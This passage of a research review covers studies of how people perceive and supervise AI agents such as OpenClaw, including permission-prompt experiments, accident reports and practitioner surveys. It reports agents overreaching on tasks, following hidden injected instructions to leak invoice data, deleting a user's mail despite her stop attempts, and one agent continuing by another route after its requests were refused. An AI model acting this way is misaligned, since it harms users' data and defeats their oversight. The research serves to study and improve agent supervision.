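### People who already run a model locally

*AI is from the devil* (Zufferey, Gaballah and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 422 people from several countries about chatbots. Of these, 138 used only hosted services such as ChatGPT, 41 used only a local model on their own machine, 122 used both, and 121 used no chatbot. About half of the local users gave privacy as a reason for running a model locally. Slightly more mentioned availability, which may reflect unreliable internet connections.

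People who used both local models and hosted services reported sharing more with the hosted services than with the local models.

| Behaviour with hosted services | Hosted only | Hosted and local |
|---|---|---|
| Used them at least once a day | 42% | Over 70% |
| Used them for programming | 26% | 46% |
| Used them for emotional support | 12% | 40% |
| Had shared information about mental health | 46% | 80% |
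| Had shared information about religion | 38% | 71% |
| Had shared details of wealth | 38% | 64% |
| Had shared account credentials | 8% | 16% |

Zufferey and colleagues found that local users were about as worried as hosted-only users about what hosted services might learn, with no significant difference for any type of data.

People who run a local model might relax when they use ChatGPT because they feel they have dealt with the privacy problem. Zufferey and colleagues suggest another explanation, that people who use both are keener on chatbots and use them for more purposes. The survey asked how often people shared each type of data when it was relevant, which should reduce the effect of heavier use but cannot remove it. For example, someone who never turns to a chatbot for emotional support has fewer reasons to mention their mental health. Only a study that followed people before and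 after they installed a local model could separate these explanations.

The survey also did not measure technical skill, so it cannot show whether local users are more skilled or only more confident. Their greater use of chatbots for programming suggests some skill, but the evidence of confidence is stronger. Asked where they would first look for advice on investing money, 25% of local users chose a chatbot, compared with 7% of hosted-only users. For a diagnosis of symptoms, the figures were 28% and 12%. Skill alone would not justify this difference, because being able to install a model does not make its medical advice more reliable.

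Some of the local users may not have run a local model. In a screening survey of 1,993 people, 36% of those who used hosted services said they also had a local instance. Among respondents from South Africa, 60% used both. These figures are surprisingly high, since people usually have to install the software along with a large model, and some may have counted an ordinary phone app as a local instance. Zufferey and colleagues did not ask which software people used. They found that local use was more common in countries with slower internet connections. This supports their view that people want something that works offline, but it does not rule out that some respondents misunderstood what counts as local.

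### Distrust of the company behind a local model

For *Impressively Scary* (2025), West, Cagiltay and colleagues interviewed 21 people in the United States about models that Instagram and TikTok run on users' phones. The researchers had extracted the models from the apps, so participants could try them and see the results. TikTok's model estimated a person's age and gender whenever the app's camera was open, even with no filter switched on. Instagram's model scored a photo on more than 500 concepts as soon as the user selected it for upload. The researchers did not know what the apps did with these results, and told participants so.

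Of the eleven participants who reacted to the idea that the processing might stay on the phone, five said this would change their attitude and six said it would not. One participant found local processing "a little less malicious", but thought the app could still use the results to target advertising on the phone. Another said they would assume the worst without definite proof that the data stayed there. West and colleagues conclude that people distrusted the companies, which make money from personal data, more than the models.

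West and colleagues could also check some of participants' beliefs about when the apps analyzed photos. One participant thought the app would not analyze a photo he had only opened, because the photo was still on his device and the company would not receive it. In fact, Instagram's model could analyze a photo while it was still on the phone, before the user posted it.

These participants had not chosen local processing. They learned about it as a hidden part of apps that depend on advertising, which may explain why many found it unconvincing. People who install OpenClaw do choose it, and it is described on its home page as "Nobody's business model". That promise might reassure people who, like these participants, mainly distrust a company's motives, but it would be less relevant to someone worried that the agent will misread a message.

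### Open source and self-hosting

Evidence about what people infer from "open source" is thin. *Open AI in the Wild* (2026) examines posts on r/LocalLLaMA, a Reddit forum for people who run open models. Members commonly said they used these models for control, privacy, freedom from content restrictions and lower cost. One member calculated that processing 8 billion tokens (short pieces of text) at home used $20 of electricity, while the cheapest online provider would have charged $400.

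Forum members also complained that open models were hard to install and generally less capable than the best closed ones, so they apparently did not treat openness as a sign that a model was better in every way. The posts mainly explain why enthusiasts choose open models, and do not show how likely members think a leak or an attack is, or what a less experienced user would infer from the label.

In *Qualitative Coding Analysis through Open-Source Large Language Models*, Ngo, Nguyen Van and colleagues (2026) asked more directly about privacy and security, but they had only four participants, all researchers who analyze interviews. The participants used ChatQDA, a tool the team had built around an open model that runs on the user's own machine, to find and label important passages in a transcript.

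The participants were not especially reassured. On average, they rated the tool's security about 3 on a scale from 1 to 5, and their concern about how much data it collected averaged 3.75. One said that open-source models might protect data better in theory, but that users could not know what developers did with the information or whether the model contained malicious code. If the tool worked as described, the worry about what developers did with the information was probably exaggerated, because they would receive none. The worry about malicious code was more reasonable, since the participants had no practical way to inspect the software.

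They also judged the tool's competence separately from its privacy. They found it acceptable for picking out passages but less dependable for labelling them, partly because it sometimes changed the number of passages between steps. Four people are too few to show how common such careful judgements are, and these four had just spent an hour checking the tool's work against a transcript they had already analyzed by hand.

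Evidence about "self-hosted" is even less direct. The closest comparison is the Chinese survey's category for data that stay within the home network, including data sent to a local server. People considered this about as safe as keeping data on the device. The survey did not ask about self-hosting an agent on a rented server, which the user administers but which is outside the home. It therefore cannot show whether people feel safer because the machine is in their home or because they control it.

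### Risk and distrust among OpenClaw users

Du (2026), in *Examining Users' Behavioural Intention to Use OpenClaw Through the Cognition-Affect-Conation Framework*, asked 436 people who had used OpenClaw to rate their agreement with statements on a scale from 1 to 5. Perceived risk averaged 3.18, privacy concern 3.21 and distrust 2.94, all close to neutral. Intention to keep using OpenClaw was higher, at 3.90.

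Du used a statistical model to estimate how these attitudes were related. Among people whose other concerns were the same, those whose perceived risk was one standard deviation higher had distrust about 0.28 standard deviations higher. The difference was 0.24 for privacy concern and 0.19 for finding OpenClaw's workings hard to understand. People whose distrust was one standard deviation higher had an intention to keep using OpenClaw that was 0.22 standard deviations lower.

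Multiplying these figures suggests that the concerns had little effect on people's plans. Greater perceived risk lowered the intention to continue by about 0.06 standard deviations (0.28 × 0.22), and greater privacy concern lowered it by about 0.05. Believing that OpenClaw was more useful than the alternatives raised it by about 0.16, through a more favourable attitude. If this pattern holds, making OpenClaw more useful would do more to keep people using it than making them feel safer. Feeling safer might still affect which permissions they grant, but Du did not ask about those.

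The model is based on the assumption that concerns cause distrust, but people answered every question at the same time, so those who already distrusted OpenClaw might have reported more concerns because of that distrust. The questions also overlap. One risk statement was about incorrect or harmful outcomes, and one distrust statement was about uncertainty over reliability, so agreeing with one almost implies agreeing with the other. Only people who had used OpenClaw could take part, which excluded anyone whose distrust had kept them from trying it.

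None of the statements mentioned local storage, self-hosting or open source, so the survey cannot show whether these features reduced anyone's concern. Some answers are also hard to compare with the facts. For example, one statement expressed concern about how much personal information "OpenClaw collects". The project itself receives almost nothing, but a cloud model's provider may receive whole emails. People who agreed with the statement may have misunderstood the project's role, or they may reasonably have been thinking of the whole system.

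Another statement was that using OpenClaw involves potential risks. This is true, and the project's own security guide lists many of them. Du reports only the average for this statement and two others about risk, but that average, 3.18, suggests that many users did not agree strongly even with a statement this general.

### Checking beliefs against facts and behaviour

People do not always respond to a risk as they say they would. Zufferey and colleagues asked 258 users what would make them stop using hosted chatbots, and 53% gave privacy-related reasons. Many said they would leave if a service accessed or stored their personal data. Hosted services can already do both when users type in such data, yet these people were still using them. They may not have known this, or they may have cared less than they said.

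A label can also oversimplify what the software does. *The Illusion of Local Privacy* (2026) examines software that people use to run models on their own computers, such as LM Studio and Ollama. Running a model locally does not determine whether each part of the software copies, keeps or exposes a prompt. A user can be right that no cloud company needs to receive their prompts but wrong that the prompts disappear after the model answers, depending on the software.

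Surveys can miss this second belief if their designers share it. Zufferey and colleagues told users of local models to answer the questions about sharing and worry for hosted services only, because a local model "does not raise any privacy issue". Their survey therefore did not record how safe any of its 163 users of local models thought those models were.

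## Experiments on permissions, delegation and monitoring with AI agents

Experiments can record what people do with an agent as well as what they believe about it. No experiment appears to have compared how people respond to the same agent with and without a "local", "open source" or "self-hosted" label.

The closest studies varied other factors. In *Trust by Context, Not by Design?* (2026), people in Switzerland used a civic chatbot and then decided whether to donate their data. The researchers varied whether people saw an information label about the model and a dashboard for controlling the donation, but the chatbot was open source for everyone. Brandimarte, Gutmann and colleagues (2026) asked people in the United States and Europe whether they would adopt Smart-Scan, an imaginary AI app that reads users' email to help them write. They varied the default setting, the prominence of privacy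 risks and the regulations, but not where the app ran. Pfeuffer (2025) measured trust in an imaginary smart fridge and voice assistant before and after people saw a label grading the product's data protection. The grades described different levels of protection, so a change in trust could be a correct response to a difference in risk.

Experiments with working or simulated agents have mostly tested control cues, such as approval prompts and user-written rules. They are most informative about the later steps leading from a cue to harm, because they measure whether people stop an agent about to do something wrong.

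### Rules written before the agent acts

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) compared three ways of giving an agent permission. In August 2026, 113 people in the United States who did not work in the software industry supervised a simulated assistant through one day of errands. The assistant sorted their inbox and calendar, got them to the airport and finished their trip plans. Of its 18 scripted actions, 11 were necessary, such as booking a $35 ride to the airport. The other seven were overreach, such as reading the user's private messages or buying an unrequested $25 lounge pass.

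One group allowed or denied each action individually. For another group, a language model had reviewed the actions beforehand. It let eight necessary actions through and referred the other ten to the user, including all seven cases of overreach. The last group chose a standing rule ("Do it automatically", "Ask me first" or "Never") for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and accessing private information. Five necessary actions, such as looking up the travel time to the airport, fell outside these categories and ran without a prompt.

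| | Approved each action | Model referred some actions | Wrote rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Time on rules and decisions | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

The people who wrote rules blocked the least overreach. After adjusting for the particular actions and their order, Yan estimated that they blocked 20.1 percentage points less of it than people who approved each action (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1), and 14.5 points less than the model-review group (3.2 to 25.8). Most necessary actions went ahead in every group, so the other groups did not do better simply by refusing everything.

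Participants deferred most decisions by choosing "Ask me first" for 114 of their 140 rules, and 16 of the 35 participants chose it for all four of their rules. Each participant faced seven overreach actions, for a total of 245.

| Rule that applied | Overreach actions | Carried out | Blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do it automatically | 15 | 15 | 0 |
| Ask me first | 199 | 133 | 66 |
| Never | 31 | 0 | 31 |
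| Total | 245 | 148 | 97 |

A person had therefore seen and approved a prompt for about 90% of the overreach that went ahead. In the model-review group, this was true of all the overreach that went ahead, because the model caught every case and people then let 46% of them through.

"Ask me first" was a reasonable rule for spending, sending and deleting. Choosing "Never" for all four categories would have stopped all the overreach, but also six of the 11 necessary actions. "Ask me first" was a poorer choice for private information, because both actions in that category were overreach and "Never" would have blocked no necessary actions. Participants could not know this in advance, and 23 of the 35 chose to be asked.

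Firmer rules would not have given complete protection in a real product either. The experiment used a fixed category for each action, but a product's software would have to work out the categories. Yan tested a language model that sorts tools by their descriptions, and its errors would have let through 14% of the tools that a "Never" rule should have stopped.

### Why the rule writers approved more

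People who wrote rules approved 67% of the overreach actions in their prompts, compared with 40% among people asked to approve each action and 46% in the model-review group. Writing the rules may have made people more lenient, but several other explanations are possible.

People who strongly objected to an action could rule it out with "Never", so the prompts about it went to more permissive users. This can explain part of the difference in approval rates, but not the difference in how much overreach went ahead. Rule writers personally approved 133 of all 245 overreach actions (54%), more than either of the other groups, and that doesn't count the actions that ran automatically.

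People may also have welcomed some of the overreach. Yan counted an action as overreach even if it did no harm, and most people in every group were happy for the assistant to call the airport and confirm the flight.

| Overreach action | Approved each action | Model referred some actions | Wrote rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call the airport | 88% | 84% | 100% |
| Add $12 travel insurance | 35% | 50% | 61% |
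| Permanently delete an old timesheet | 35% | 36% | 59% |
| Read recent bank transactions | 35% | 41% | 65% |
| Post publicly about the trip | 21% | 30% | 48% |
| Buy a $25 lounge pass | 32% | 39% | 61% |
| Read private messages | 35% | 43% | 74% |

Leaving out the call to the airport lowers the approval rates to 32%, 40% and 61%, so the gap remains. Some approvals also contradicted the answers participants had given about similar actions before the simulated day began. In 56 cases, a rule writer had said the assistant should never do something but later received a prompt about it, and they approved it in 24 of them. They may have changed their minds once they saw the details, or approved without much thought.

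Fatigue does not fit the pattern in this short session, because people who approved each action answered the most prompts and were still the strictest, and the model-review group answered about as many prompts as the rule writers. Fatigue could matter more with longer use. In *Habituation at the Gate* (2026), an observational study, people reviewing code written by agents approved more of it over time and commented 28% less. Some users stop reviewing altogether, and 80 of the 290 reports in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) involved automatic approval.

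The way Yan filled the groups is a more serious concern. The first 100 submissions left only 16 usable participants in the rules group, compared with 34 and 44 in the others, so Yan recruited more people for that group alone. The late recruits do not explain the result, because the gaps were slightly larger without them (25 and 19 percentage points). But if participants were equally likely to be assigned to each group, an imbalance as large as the original one would occur by chance less than once in 500 times. More people may have given up during the extra step of writing rules, so those who remained in that group may have been more patient or agreeable.

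If writing rules did cause the leniency, it may have done so by making people feel protected. Someone who has just set up safeguards may assume that they will stop anything dangerous, so whatever gets through is probably fine. This would resemble the control paradox. However, all three groups reported feeling highly in control, with no reliable difference between them. The single question used to measure this may have been too crude to detect a difference, but the experiment provides no direct evidence that reassurance was the cause.

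People who wrote rules also differed from the others in when they first thought about each kind of action and which prompts they saw. To isolate the effect of writing rules, an experimenter could show identical prompts to people who had written rules and people who had not. Yan's comparison with model review is also less reliable than the comparison with approving each action, because the difference from model review was no longer statistically significant after a correction for multiple comparisons. No group had anything real at stake, and people might have guarded their own bank records more carefully.

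### What an approval prompt leaves out

A user can read a permission prompt carefully and still lack the information needed to judge it. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a user asks an agent to compare supplier invoices and send the auditor only the totals. A note from a supplier contains hidden instructions, and the agent copies the full invoice rows into a file called report.csv. It then asks permission to send the file to the auditor. The recipient is correct and the file name looks ordinary, so the user can't tell from the request that the file contains data they had told the agent not to send.

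The researchers recruited 80 volunteers to test whether more information helps, and assigned 20 to each of four kinds of prompt. Each person judged 12 requests, half of them unsafe.

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
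| Those details, the user's original instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, with a summary of the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

People with the shortest prompt approved far more legitimate requests than unsafe ones, so they were not approving everything blindly, but they still approved more than half of the unsafe requests. Most of the improvement came from giving people more facts. The summary may have helped further, but the adjusted estimate ranges from about 20 percentage points fewer unsafe approvals than with the log to about 4 points more. The summary did no better than the log on violations that depended on several linked steps, where people approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with either one.

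The better prompts took about twice as long to answer. Participants knew their job was to judge requests, and half the requests were unsafe. A user who rarely sees an unsafe request has less reason to spend half a minute on each prompt, so the error rate in ordinary use could well be higher.

### Leaks in messages people have read

People also approve leaks they can see, so missing information cannot explain every failure. Zhang, Guo and Li (2024), in *Privacy Leakage Overshadowed by Views of AI*, asked 300 people in the United States to write a message in one of six imagined situations, such as answering a friend who wanted help with a job opportunity. Each person then read an agent's version and chose their own, the agent's or "both look good". The agent's version always contained sensitive details, such as another candidate's traumatic experience in the job example. The researchers did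 not mention privacy until people had chosen. They then pointed out the sensitive details and asked how harmful it would be to share them.

The researchers counted a disclosed detail as a leak only if the participant had rated it as harmful. On average, people disclosed 15.7% of such details in their own drafts. When they chose between their own draft and the agent's, the figure rose to 38.4%, or 55.0% if "both look good" counts as accepting the agent's version. That answer probably should count when an agent sends its draft unless the user objects.

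Zhang, Guo and Li identified six patterns in these choices. They also asked people to rate their trust in the agent from 1 to 7 before they saw its draft and again after they learned about the leaks.

| Pattern | Share of people | Median trust before | Median trust after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rejected the agent's draft and mentioned privacy | 28.3% | 5 | 2 |
| Rejected it for other reasons, later saw harm | 12.7% | 5 | 3.5 |
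| Rejected it for other reasons, saw no harm | 7.3% | 5 | 5 |
| Accepted it, later saw harm | 21.3% | 6 | 5 |
| Accepted it, saw no harm | 19.3% | 6 | 6 |
| Had included the harmful details in their own draft | 9.7% | High | No clear change |

Only people in the first pattern noticed the leak. Another 20% avoided it by accident, usually because they preferred their own writing style to the agent's. If a later agent wrote more like them, they might accept the same leak.

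Over half of the people who accepted the draft and later saw harm in it had praised its detail, which made it seem useful and accurate, but they should have removed some of that detail. When they learned about the leaks, their median trust fell by only one point, and their comfort with delegating tasks to the agent did not change significantly. The people who saw no harm had no reason of their own to trust the agent less, but in some situations the information belonged to someone else, such as a therapist's patient.

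The researchers selected cases in which the agent had already revealed everything sensitive, so these percentages don't show how often leaks would occur in everyday use. People also had to choose between complete drafts, whereas a real user could accept the agent's version and delete a sentence.

### Watching an agent work

People who watch an agent live can stop it before it finishes. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested this on web pages with manipulative designs, such as a box already ticked to share data. Participants used some pages themselves and supervised an agent on others, where they could take over at any time.

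People avoided ten of 16 kinds of manipulation more often when supervising than when working alone, four equally often and two less often. For example, 80% avoided harmful default settings when supervising, compared with 33% when working alone. Judging from the percentages, each comparison included only about a dozen people, so the difference for any one kind of manipulation is uncertain.

Supervision helped mainly because people often stopped a task when the agent did something unexpected, such as skipping the terms and conditions, and so avoided manipulations they had not noticed. Otherwise they tended to accept the agent's choices without much thought. They were slightly less likely to report noticing a manipulation when supervising than when working alone. Many looked only at the items or tabs the agent had opened. One participant said that when the agent clicked on a product, "I did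 not even see other ones".

This kind of caution depends on the agent doing something visibly odd, and a small mistake in a sensible-looking plan gives the supervisor less warning. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026) describes a study in which 248 people used an agent for errands such as booking flights and making payments. The quality of the agent's plan and the user's involvement in carrying it out both affected how well trust matched the agent's performance. *Assistant or Actor?* (Pochampally, An and Chen, 2026) reports that plausible plans with subtle errors easily led people in that study to misjudge the agent.

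### An agent that asks only when it detects a risk

An agent could make oversight easier by asking for approval only when it detects a possible leak. In *Autonomy Reshapes How Personalization Affects Privacy Concerns and Trust in LLM Agents*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested this approach, which they call risk-contingent autonomy, with 450 people in the United States. Each person supplied three facts for a group chat and three real secrets to keep from the others in the chat. An agent then wrote their messages in a simulated conversation with colleagues or relatives.

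The researchers divided people into nine groups of 50. Depending on the group, the agent had access to everything the person had supplied, only the harmless facts, or none of it. It also asked for approval of every message, no messages, or only those in which a separate model had detected sensitive information.

When the agent knew the secrets, people who approved only flagged messages felt more in control than people who approved every message, by 0.48 points on a five-point scale, even though they had fewer chances to intervene. They were also less worried about privacy and trusted the agent more. The table gives trust on a seven-point scale for a man without a degree and with average scores on the other traits, calculated from the study's regression results.

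| Messages needing approval | Agent knew the secrets | Agent knew only harmless facts | Agent knew nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 4.57 | 5.45 | 5.53 |
| Only flagged ones | 5.06 | 5.22 | 5.43 |
| None | 4.48 | 5.43 | 5.22 |

Giving the agent the secrets lowered trust by 0.88 points when people approved every message, but by only 0.16 points when they approved flagged ones. The drop was smaller with flagged approval both because people trusted the agent that had the secrets more than they did when approving every message, and because they trusted the agent that didn't have them less.

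In Lee and See's terms, their trust had lower resolution, because it differed less between an agent that could reveal secrets and one that could not. Whether it was also better calibrated depends on how many leaks the detector catches. If the detector catches nearly all of them and the user then removes them, the two agents are almost equally safe, and people are right to trust them about equally. If the detector misses many, people are trusting a dangerous agent almost as much as a safe one.

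The detector also has to catch enough leaks to make up for those it misses, which are sent without the user reviewing them. Suppose, with invented figures, that a user removes 60% of leaks when approving every message and 80% of the leaks that the detector flags. The detector must then flag more than 75% of all leaks to protect the user better than approving every message would, since 80% of 75% is 60%.

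The experiment gives reason to doubt that the extra trust reflected better protection. When the agent knew the secrets, it revealed at least one to every participant. Of the 50 people who approved flagged messages, 34 noticed sensitive information and 28 removed some of it. Of the 50 who approved every message, 31 noticed sensitive information and 30 removed some of it. These differences are small and could be due to chance, and the counts do not measure how many secrets got through in total, but they show no clear gain in safety alongside the extra trust.

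The results also describe people for whom the detector had mostly worked, because Zhang and colleagues replaced three participants who had received only false alarms and 11 for whom the detector had missed a leak and never given a correct warning. Replacing them made sense for studying how people react to being asked at the right moment. But if those 11 were all in the group that had given the agent secrets and approved only flagged messages, the detector had failed completely for about a fifth of that group. A real product could not replace these users, and they would not have been warned about the leak.

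### Students using OpenClaw

Pochampally and colleagues observed 20 computer science undergraduates at Virginia Tech using OpenClaw, a real local agent, for about 45 minutes each. The students worked on a study computer with invented documents and a test email account. They had all used ChatGPT, but none had used OpenClaw or a similar agent. They completed five tasks and rated each one from 1 to 5.

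| Task | Success | Trust | Wanted the agent to ask first | Wanted to check the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find a payment deadline | 4.80 | 3.90 | 2.85 | 3.45 |
| Write and send an email to a professor | 3.70 | 3.10 | 4.65 | 3.80 |
| Compare internship offers | 4.70 | 3.95 | 2.50 | 3.65 |
| Plan two days of work | 4.30 | 3.85 | 2.55 | 3.15 |
| Check an assignment before submission | 4.80 | 3.80 | 2.40 | 3.35 |

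The students did not rate their trust before using OpenClaw, so the study cannot show whether using it changed their trust. It does show that their trust depended on the task. Trust was lowest for the email and returned to its earlier level for the next task, so one uncomfortable experience did not make them distrust the agent in general. Comparing internships involved a similar level of risk, but the student could ignore the agent's recommendation. Checking an assignment had higher stakes, but the agent only identified a file and left the submission to the student.

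All 20 students said it was a risk for the agent to send the email without confirmation. The researchers call their discomfort delegation regret: the user regrets that the agent acted without their approval, even if it did the job well. Eight students were also surprised that OpenClaw had saved a schedule as a file when they expected only an answer.

However, sending the email was part of the assigned task, so "unauthorized" is too strong. One student acknowledged telling OpenClaw to send the email but thought it should have asked again first. The researchers also inferred regret from written answers to a question that invited complaints by asking about the most confusing or risky part of each task. The email was always the second task, and its lower success rating suggests that some of the distrust was about quality.

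The study provides less evidence about checking. Students' desire to check results did not differ significantly between tasks. The researchers did not report how often students opened a file or compared an answer with its source, or plant errors to see who would find them. The students' strong wish for approval prompts does not show that they would have used them well. Yan's participants had such prompts and still approved much of the overreach.

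Before they started, 15 of the 20 students were concerned about security and unintended actions, and 14 about the privacy of their files or accounts, even though the agent ran on the user's machine. They all used the same local, open-source agent, so these sessions don't show whether a hosted one would have worried them more.

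## How people supervise agents in everyday use

People who use an agent every day can loosen its settings, get used to its prompts and learn from its mistakes. Researchers are unlikely to see these changes in a short experiment, so evidence about everyday use comes from online posts, accident reports, interviews and companies' usage logs. These sources cover people working with real files and accounts, but they are weaker evidence than an experiment for why people supervise as they do.

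### What OpenClaw users post about

Ma and colleagues used the 1.1 million Reddit posts and comments from their keyword search to study what people value in OpenClaw. A language model first picked out 187,479 that seemed to describe the writer's own experience. GPT-5 mini then assigned each one a main value, such as privacy or affordability, and recorded which part of the agent it concerned and whether the writer described the value as met. The researchers dropped posts without clear answers, leaving 73,093, and sorted the values into six groups. The shares in the table are calculated from other percentages in the study.

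| Group | What the posts concern | Approximate share of posts | Value met |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dependable operation | Whether the agent works and can be repaired | 25% | 46.9% |
| Autonomous operation | The user's own goals and peace of mind while the agent acts | 24% | 77.3% |
| Affordable operation | Money and computing resources | 23% | 47.9% |
| Bounded reach | What the agent may access and who controls that | 10% | 44.4% |
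| Reviewability | Whether users can see, approve and answer for its actions | 10% | 53.9% |
| Equitable access | Who is able to use the agent at all | 9% | 42.8% |

Only about one post in ten concerned what the agent could access, and that group also includes posts about authorship and ownership. People may care about access more than this suggests, since they have reason to post about an unexpected bill or a failed task but not about a well-configured agent or a leak they haven't noticed.

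The model marked a value as unmet if the writer felt it was under threat, or wanted it and could not get it. A general worry therefore counted, so the 44.4% figure does not mean that most of these writers suffered a leak or an attack. Ma and colleagues found that posts about risk typically described access the writers had granted rather than damage they had suffered. The gap between bounded reach and autonomous operation could also arise because people complain more about some parts of the agent than others. After an adjustment for this, posts about reach still described the value as met 10.8 percentage points less often than expected, and posts about autonomy 17 points more often.

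Ma and colleagues also report that users "kept widening what the agent could touch". One user was arranging a phone number and a debit card for their agent. This finding comes from a close reading of 240 excerpts, only 40 of them about autonomous operation, so the evidence is much thinner than the size of the dataset suggests. One researcher did the initial labelling. People who write about what an agent can do on its own are also especially likely to be giving it more to do. The study therefore shows that some users widen access, but not how many.

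The excerpts about bounded reach describe people setting limits. One user ran OpenClaw on LightSail, Amazon's rented servers, to keep it away from personal files. Another kept local models "for internal stuff only", and a third gave each agent its own virtual machine. These users matched their precautions to particular dangers, which Lee and See would call trust with high specificity. The LightSail user gained protection by moving the agent off the home computer, although a "runs on your machine" label might suggest that running it locally is safer.

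Other users had a less accurate picture. One wrote that OpenClaw's default settings left the gateway open to anyone who found its address, and Ma and colleagues treat this claim as fact. An ordinary installation does not do this, but some container versions do, so the user may have been running one of those or may have been mistaken. Posts like this are evidence of the risk users perceive, which can be higher or lower than the actual risk.

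The percentages are shares of posts, not of users, because Ma and colleagues could not tell whether one person had written many of the posts. The language model's coding is also uncertain. Six people who checked its labels on 400 posts agreed with its choice of value about 94% of the time, but they saw the model's answer before giving their own. The scores also suggest the model did much worse on the rarer values.

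### Checkpoints and interruptions

Posts about reviewability suggest that users object more to answering requests while the agent works than to having a checkpoint. Ma and colleagues distinguish between a gate the user sets once, a request the user must answer during the task, and a record the user can read afterwards. One satisfied user had a single gate, for the agent's outgoing messages: "nothing sends without a human".

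Permission requests during a task caused more trouble. One user's Mac Mini kept showing permission prompts for actions the user had just told the agent to take. Another user ran OpenClaw on a machine without a screen, where the approval windows never appeared, and had to keep a browser open to approve each step. A third user's task stalled on a request to approve something already on the allowed list.

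A user in any of these situations might turn off the prompts without believing the agent had become safer. Posts about the effort of supervision described the underlying value as met only 29.4% of the time, and the figure was below half in every group. People who find supervision easy may seldom mention it, so these posts are better evidence of what annoys users than of how often they are annoyed.

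Failures led some people to check more. One user added the rule "Verify before asserting" after the agent said an untested feature worked. Others switched models or gave the agent less ambitious work. People in these excerpts rarely gave up on OpenClaw, even after repeated failures.

### When agents damage files

Accident reports show what can happen when supervision fails. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* examines 290 public reports about 13 agent programs, mostly used for coding, from February 2024 to March 2026. Of these, 158 describe confirmed harm, 49 demonstrate an attack and 83 describe a weakness that had not yet harmed anyone. One report could have several causes.

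| Cause | Reports |
|---|---|
| The software around the model, such as a filter that missed a dangerous command | 218 |
| The model, such as a wrong action or an ignored instruction | 168 |
| The user's review | 105 |
| Automatic approval (part of the user's review) | 80 |
| An uninformative approval prompt (part of the user's review) | 31 |

In one case, a user of the coding tool Cursor switched off its deletion protection so that the agent could remove duplicate files, and apparently left it off afterwards. The agent later deleted 90% of the project. In other cases, the approval prompt gave the user too little information. A request to run a file called setup.py looks routine, but a user who approves it also approves everything in the file.

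The study attributes automatic approval to fatigue, because people who don't use it can face hundreds of prompts in a session. But an accident report is better evidence that someone had turned the prompts off than of why they did so. The counts also don't measure how much automatic approval raises the risk, because they leave out sessions in which nothing went wrong.

Another 28 reports involved an instruction that dropped out of the agent's working memory. A model can read only a limited amount of text at once, so in a long session the software condenses the earlier conversation and may leave out a rule such as "ask me first".

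Summer Yue, a director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, described such a failure on the social network X in February 2026. She had asked OpenClaw to suggest emails to delete or archive and to wait for her confirmation. This had worked on a less important mailbox, and she had come to trust the agent with email. Her main mailbox was so large that the software condensed the conversation and lost the instruction. The agent started deleting messages and kept going, despite her attempts to stop it from her phone, until she ran to the Mac mini it was running on.

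Yue's instruction looked like an approval gate but was only text in the conversation. A limit enforced by ordinary code would have remained in place when the conversation was condensed. Running the agent at home let her physically reach the machine but did not prevent the error. She attributed her confidence to the agent's success on the smaller mailbox, and nothing in her account suggests that local storage or open code had reassured her.

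The file study proposes YoloFS, a filesystem that sits between the agent and the user's real files. Suppose an agent builds a program that includes a malicious component, which tries to steal a login key and alter a settings file. An ordinary prompt would show the user only the build command. YoloFS lets the command run but holds its changes in a separate area, so the real settings file stays as it was. When the component tries to read the key, YoloFS stops it and asks the user about that specific file, because nobody can undo a leak. After each command, the agent sees which files changed and can return to an earlier version. At the end, the user reviews the remaining changes and accepts or discards them.

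The researchers tested this on 11 small projects in which a routine command did hidden damage, such as a code checker that deleted source files. Without YoloFS, Claude Code let the damage happen in ten projects and asked the user in one. With YoloFS, it detected and reversed the damage in eight. In the other three, it treated the damage as normal, but the real files would not change unless the user approved. On 112 routine tasks, YoloFS reduced the average number of user decisions per task from 0.9 to 0.4, with about the same success rate.

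No person took part in these tests. A script answered the permission requests and allowed them wherever it could, so the results do not show whether users would catch the three cases the agent missed. People might also skim a long list of changes at the end of a day. YoloFS protects only files, so it could not have restored Yue's mail or recalled a payment.

### What software practitioners say they check

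In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) asked people who use coding agents at work how they decide what to allow. They interviewed 18 practitioners between June and August 2026 and then surveyed 115 people, 107 of whom answered the questions about permissions.

| Circumstance | Response |
|---|---|
| The agent only wants to read | 98% more likely to grant |
| The agent works in a controlled or isolated environment | 82% more likely |
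| The access has clear limits | 81% more likely |
| The respondent trusts the tool or its maker | 57% more likely |
| The agent wants to delete files | 69% less likely |
| The request does not fit the task | 67% less likely |
| The request involves sensitive data | 62% would never grant |
| The request involves email or other personal information | 59% would never grant |
| The agent wants full administrator rights | 56% would never grant |

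These answers suggest that practitioners think about scope more often than they rely on general trust in a product. Letting an agent read data is less cautious than it sounds, though, because an agent with a network connection can leak what it reads. The respondents seem to recognize this for sensitive data. The share who would never grant access to email is striking, given that handling email is one of OpenClaw's main uses, but the respondents were thinking about coding tools.

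Being able to undo changes also mattered. One interviewee worried about deletion but relied on backups and on Git, a system that keeps earlier versions of code. These protect only what has been saved to them. In the file-damage study, users could not fully reverse the losses in 40% of the cases with a known outcome. Those losses included personal documents without backups and work not yet saved in Git.

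Limits on access do not ensure that an agent keeps to its task. One interviewee gave an agent access to a whole workspace and asked it to change one project, but it changed others too. Another interviewee refused several of an agent's requests. The agent then stopped asking and continued in a different way, and the interviewee could not tell whether it was complying with the refusals.

The survey probably overstates how attentive people are. About 70% said they pay close attention to permissions, but only 48% said they read requests carefully, and 34% said they had become less careful over time. Salerno and colleagues did not observe anyone using an agent. They also recruited through professional contacts and online communities, which may have attracted people with strong views on permissions.

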